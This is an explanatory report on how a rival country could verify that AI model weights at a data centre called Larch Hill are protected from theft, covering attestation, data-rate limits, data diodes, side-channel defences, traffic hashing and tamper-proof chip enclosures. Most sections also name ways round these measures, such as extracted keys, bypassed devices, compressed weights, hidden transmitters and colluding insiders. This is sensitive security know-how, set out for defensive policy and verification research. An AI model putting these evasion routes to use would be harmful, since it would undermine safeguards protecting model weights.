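Some of the instruments A and B would need already exist. Cloud companies rent out servers whose chips sign reports about the software they are running, and engineers can build slow or one-way data links from ordinary parts. Other devices exist mainly as designs, including one that would let B check all of Larch Hill's traffic and one that would lock a model to particular chips. Any of these would let B rely less on A's laboratory and more on its own measurements or calculations.

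### Remote attestation

Suppose B's analysts have read the program that guards the weights, and B wants to know whether a server at Larch Hill is really running it. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its hardware and software, works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Specialists call this hash a measurement, and changing one character of the program changes it completely.
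3. B sends the server a new random number, so that A can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement and B's number with its secret key.
5. B checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program its analysts read.

Companies mainly use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt data. In Nvidia's published design for running a confidential model on a customer's own machines, the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after checking the attestation. The chips then work on unencrypted weights inside protected memory, so the secrecy of the weights depends on that protection.

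Attestation would let a centre like Huawei's check what is installed without taking A's word for it. Attestation works best if outsiders can read the program. The Canadian company Cohere already sells a service that uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from Cohere itself. It plans to publish the full software so that independent auditors can check for leaks, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

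#### Weak points

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If B's analysts overlook a function that exports the weights, attestation will still confirm that Larch Hill is running the program they reviewed.

B also has to trust the manufacturer, because only the manufacturer's certificate proves that the key belongs to a real chip. If the manufacturer is in A, A's government could order it to certify a fake chip. If it is in B, A will suspect that the chip has a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that chip companies cut back on security testing to get new products to market quickly, and that buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are.

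Commercial designs lack protection against physical attacks, which matters more when the chip sits in the other side's building. Someone who extracted the secret key could sign false statements that would pass every check. The same weakness affects proposals for chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a thief with the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

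According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the AI chip also depends on the server's main processor, which encrypts the weights before sending them to the chip. B would therefore need sound evidence about both, often from two manufacturers. Some AI chips do not support confidential computing. elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support it, although Anthropic runs models on them as well as on Nvidia and Amazon chips. A certificate based on attestation would have to cover every type of chip that handles the weights.

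### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. The Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. The model's builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key.

A server has to pass attestation before it gets the key. The service that releases the key encrypts it so that only that server can read it, which stops a thief from obtaining it with another machine's attestation. Permission also expires, and a server that fails to renew it must stop work and erase the key, as an OPAQUE executive explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

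OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds, but the public demonstration used no protected chip or real model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the demonstration runs the server and the key service as one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, as the rule required.

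The standard's 91 public tests have the same limitation. The software passed them all, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of AI chips. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the run a self-test, not independent certification.

A and B could adapt the manifest by requiring B's signature on every list of approved programs. A's company then couldn't change anything without B's consent, but B could also delay an urgent repair or shut the model down by refusing to renew. A would be more likely to send B a copy of each attestation and keep sole control of the key. B would then learn of a software change soon after it happened, but couldn't prevent it.

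Reports from different chips would be easier to compare in a common format. The Linux Foundation has taken on one such format, TRACE, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII. Even with a common format, B would still have to decide whether to trust the chips.

### Slow links

A limit on outgoing data requires much less trust in a manufacturer, because B can test it by timing a transfer. Suppose Larch Hill's model now takes up 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. Copying it out would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, and about 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

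A leading model stays valuable for much longer than 23 days, but probably not for six years, so the lower limit protects it far better. The lower limit also restricts the service the company can sell. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that chat services often send each token separately with about 200 bytes of overhead, although the token itself needs only about 4 bytes.

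| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Bare tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second with packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 250,000 | About 4,900 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 | About 49 |

With the usual packaging, the lower limit would allow only one or two fast conversations, so the company would have to send bare tokens across the boundary and add the packaging outside.

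#### What an inspector would have to confirm

An inspector would need to know the smallest usable size of the model, because compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut the time needed to send it out over one link from 6.3 years to 19 months. The inspector would also have to count the links, because ten of them, each limited to 10 kilobytes per second, could transmit the whole uncompressed model in under eight months.

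The limit needs to have applied continuously since the weights arrived. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. At that speed, 2 terabytes could be sent out in under three minutes, so a technician who bypassed the device during a short repair could let the weights out even after years of protection. B would need a seal on the device and a record of every interruption.

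The hardest condition to confirm is that the weights have no other way out. The inspector would have to check the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, any disks that leave the building, and signals that escape without a data cable.

### RAND's design for secure inference data centres

In August 2026 RAND proposed a type of data centre that would run trained models at SL5, the level meant to protect against the most capable states. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A simple optical diode has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so no data can travel back. B's inspectors could see for themselves that the sending end has no sensor.

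A data centre that runs a model for users needs at least one link in and one link out. A diode on the outgoing link stops an intruder from using it to send instructions in. The weights could still leave through that link, so a diode doesn't replace a limit on its speed.

RAND would also use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component's design behaves as specified. These would suit two rivals well because B could check a proof with its own software, even if it didn't trust the people who wrote it. The proof would cover only the design, so B would still have to check that the device installed at Larch Hill matched it.

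RAND thinks builders could construct such a site today with proven technologies, and urges them to start on detailed design and prototypes. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the site awkward to run, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is an advantage for certification because the site would change little after an audit, but a company that updates its software every week would probably dislike it.

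The design protects models that have already been trained. A would still need to protect the site where it trained the model, and the model's transfer from there to the protected site. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the data centres now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, so the training site could easily be the less secure of the two.

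### Looking for other ways out

Electronic equipment gives off signals that a skilled attacker might use to send data out without using the network cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, examines whether a monitoring country could reduce such leaks to a few kilobits per second. It doesn't aim to eliminate them, because a very slow leak is nearly useless. At 5 kilobits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about a century. At 1 megabit per second it would take about six months, and the limit of 10 kilobytes per second on the official link would no longer matter.

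The proposed defences combine shielding, filters, jamming, sensors, guards and surprise inspections. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers. But the analysis comes from a three-week research project, and MIRI expects governments to want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the defences.

Inspectors would also have to find hidden equipment. If someone had altered 5 per cent of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and inspectors took apart ten at random, they would have a 40 per cent chance of opening at least one altered rack. For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to take apart 45 racks, worth $180 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million each. A thief who altered only one rack in a thousand would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping an inspection of ten racks.

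MIRI assumes that the cheater is the site's owner, who has signed an agreement and fears being caught. That assumption only partly fits Larch Hill. Country A has no reason to smuggle out its own model, though it might hide a gap in the defences to keep its certificate. A third country's spies have signed no agreement, and they might not be identified even if someone found a transmitter they had hidden.

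### Checking the traffic afterwards

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way for B to check later what data left the building. Devices on every data cable would compute hashes of all traffic in and out, and B would receive only the hashes. Months later, B could pick an hour at random and challenge A to enter the original data from that hour into a secure facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hashes and that the declared model had produced the answers in it. Weights disguised as ordinary answers should fail this check.

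Each side would worry about the other's equipment. A could use a passive splitter, which sends part of the light in a fibre down a second path, to confirm that B was receiving only the correct hashes. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needs. The two governments would therefore not need a processor that they both trust.

Limits on data transfer speed make these checks more effective because they prolong a theft. At 1 megabyte per second, a theft would take about 556 hours. If B checked ten random hours from that year, it would have a 48 per cent chance of including at least one hour of the theft. At 10 kilobytes per second, the theft would continue all year, so any hour B checked would include part of it. B would still discover the theft only afterwards, and only if the facility could reproduce the model's answers exactly enough to recognise a disguised one.

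The method also assumes that guards stop anyone from bypassing the devices, and that A stores all the original data for as long as B may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues had not built a demonstration device when they published in April 2026, but they expected one to take a small team of engineers a few months. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system that also uses simple devices to record the traffic and isolated computers to examine random samples.

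### Locking the weights to particular chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the checks into the equipment around each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data going in and out. This processor could encrypt the weights before they left the case, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file from the network could not use it. If someone tried to open the case, the processor would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

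This would address the physical attacks that commercial chips' security guarantees exclude, if the case could withstand an attack by a state. The proposal also assumes that all sides can inspect the design and monitor the factories. Rivals could design the device together, or each could supply its own guarantee processor. With two processors, the device would lock whenever their outputs differed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor.

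Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That might deter a country that needed thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being tested.

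In the technical part of their series *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and colleagues cover options from software changes to new hardware. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. No published trial appears to show a complete device withstanding a state-level attack.

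### The wider verification proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of checking whether a country is following rules on AI. They call these layers, because each could eventually work alone and several together would be harder to evade. The table's middle column applies each layer to Larch Hill.

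| Layer | What B might learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which software handles the weights | Suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Taps on networks | Whether traffic matches the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the chips did undeclared work | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
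| Whistleblower programmes | Copies or gaps that staff know about | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of theft or of copies elsewhere | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. With little preparation, the last three could give some assurance, though nobody knows how much.

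The six layers concern work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A thief needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model. MIRI notes that a single modern rack can hold more than two copies of even the largest models. B might therefore verify every large data centre in A and still miss a stolen copy running on one rack.

The survey by Scher and Thiergart covers methods with different aims: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirming that a test result belongs to the right model. It assumes that governments have strong political will and that the states trying to cheat are well resourced. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods were years from use and doubted that existing chips could resist such states. But they thought more access could often make up for missing technology, so B might send inspectors where it couldn't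 yet rely on chips.

One method they considered nearly ready resembles the limit on outgoing data. A group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to share a large training run with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. If A and B built such links to restrict training, they could use the same equipment to slow the theft of weights.

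### Insiders, earlier copies and government orders

The devices can enforce rules about who may approve a program or open a case, but they can't detect whether those people are honest. If two engineers at Larch Hill can approve new software, and both work for a third country, they can approve a program that exports the weights. Attestation will correctly show that the server is running approved software. A slow link would still delay the theft, unless the same people could have the link removed.

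A device installed today also cannot show what happened to the weights last year. Encryption would help if it began with the first checkpoint, because any copy taken later would be unreadable without the right hardware. The company would then need protected chips throughout training, which uses thousands of chips together. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. Whatever A installed, it would remain uncertain whether existing models had been copied while they were unencrypted on ordinary servers.

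A's government could also order the company to hand over the weights. If the company complied by changing the software at Larch Hill, B would at least see an unfamiliar measurement, provided it received every attestation. But if the government copied the weights at the training site before they reached Larch Hill, the devices at Larch Hill would still report accurately, and their reports would not reveal the copy.
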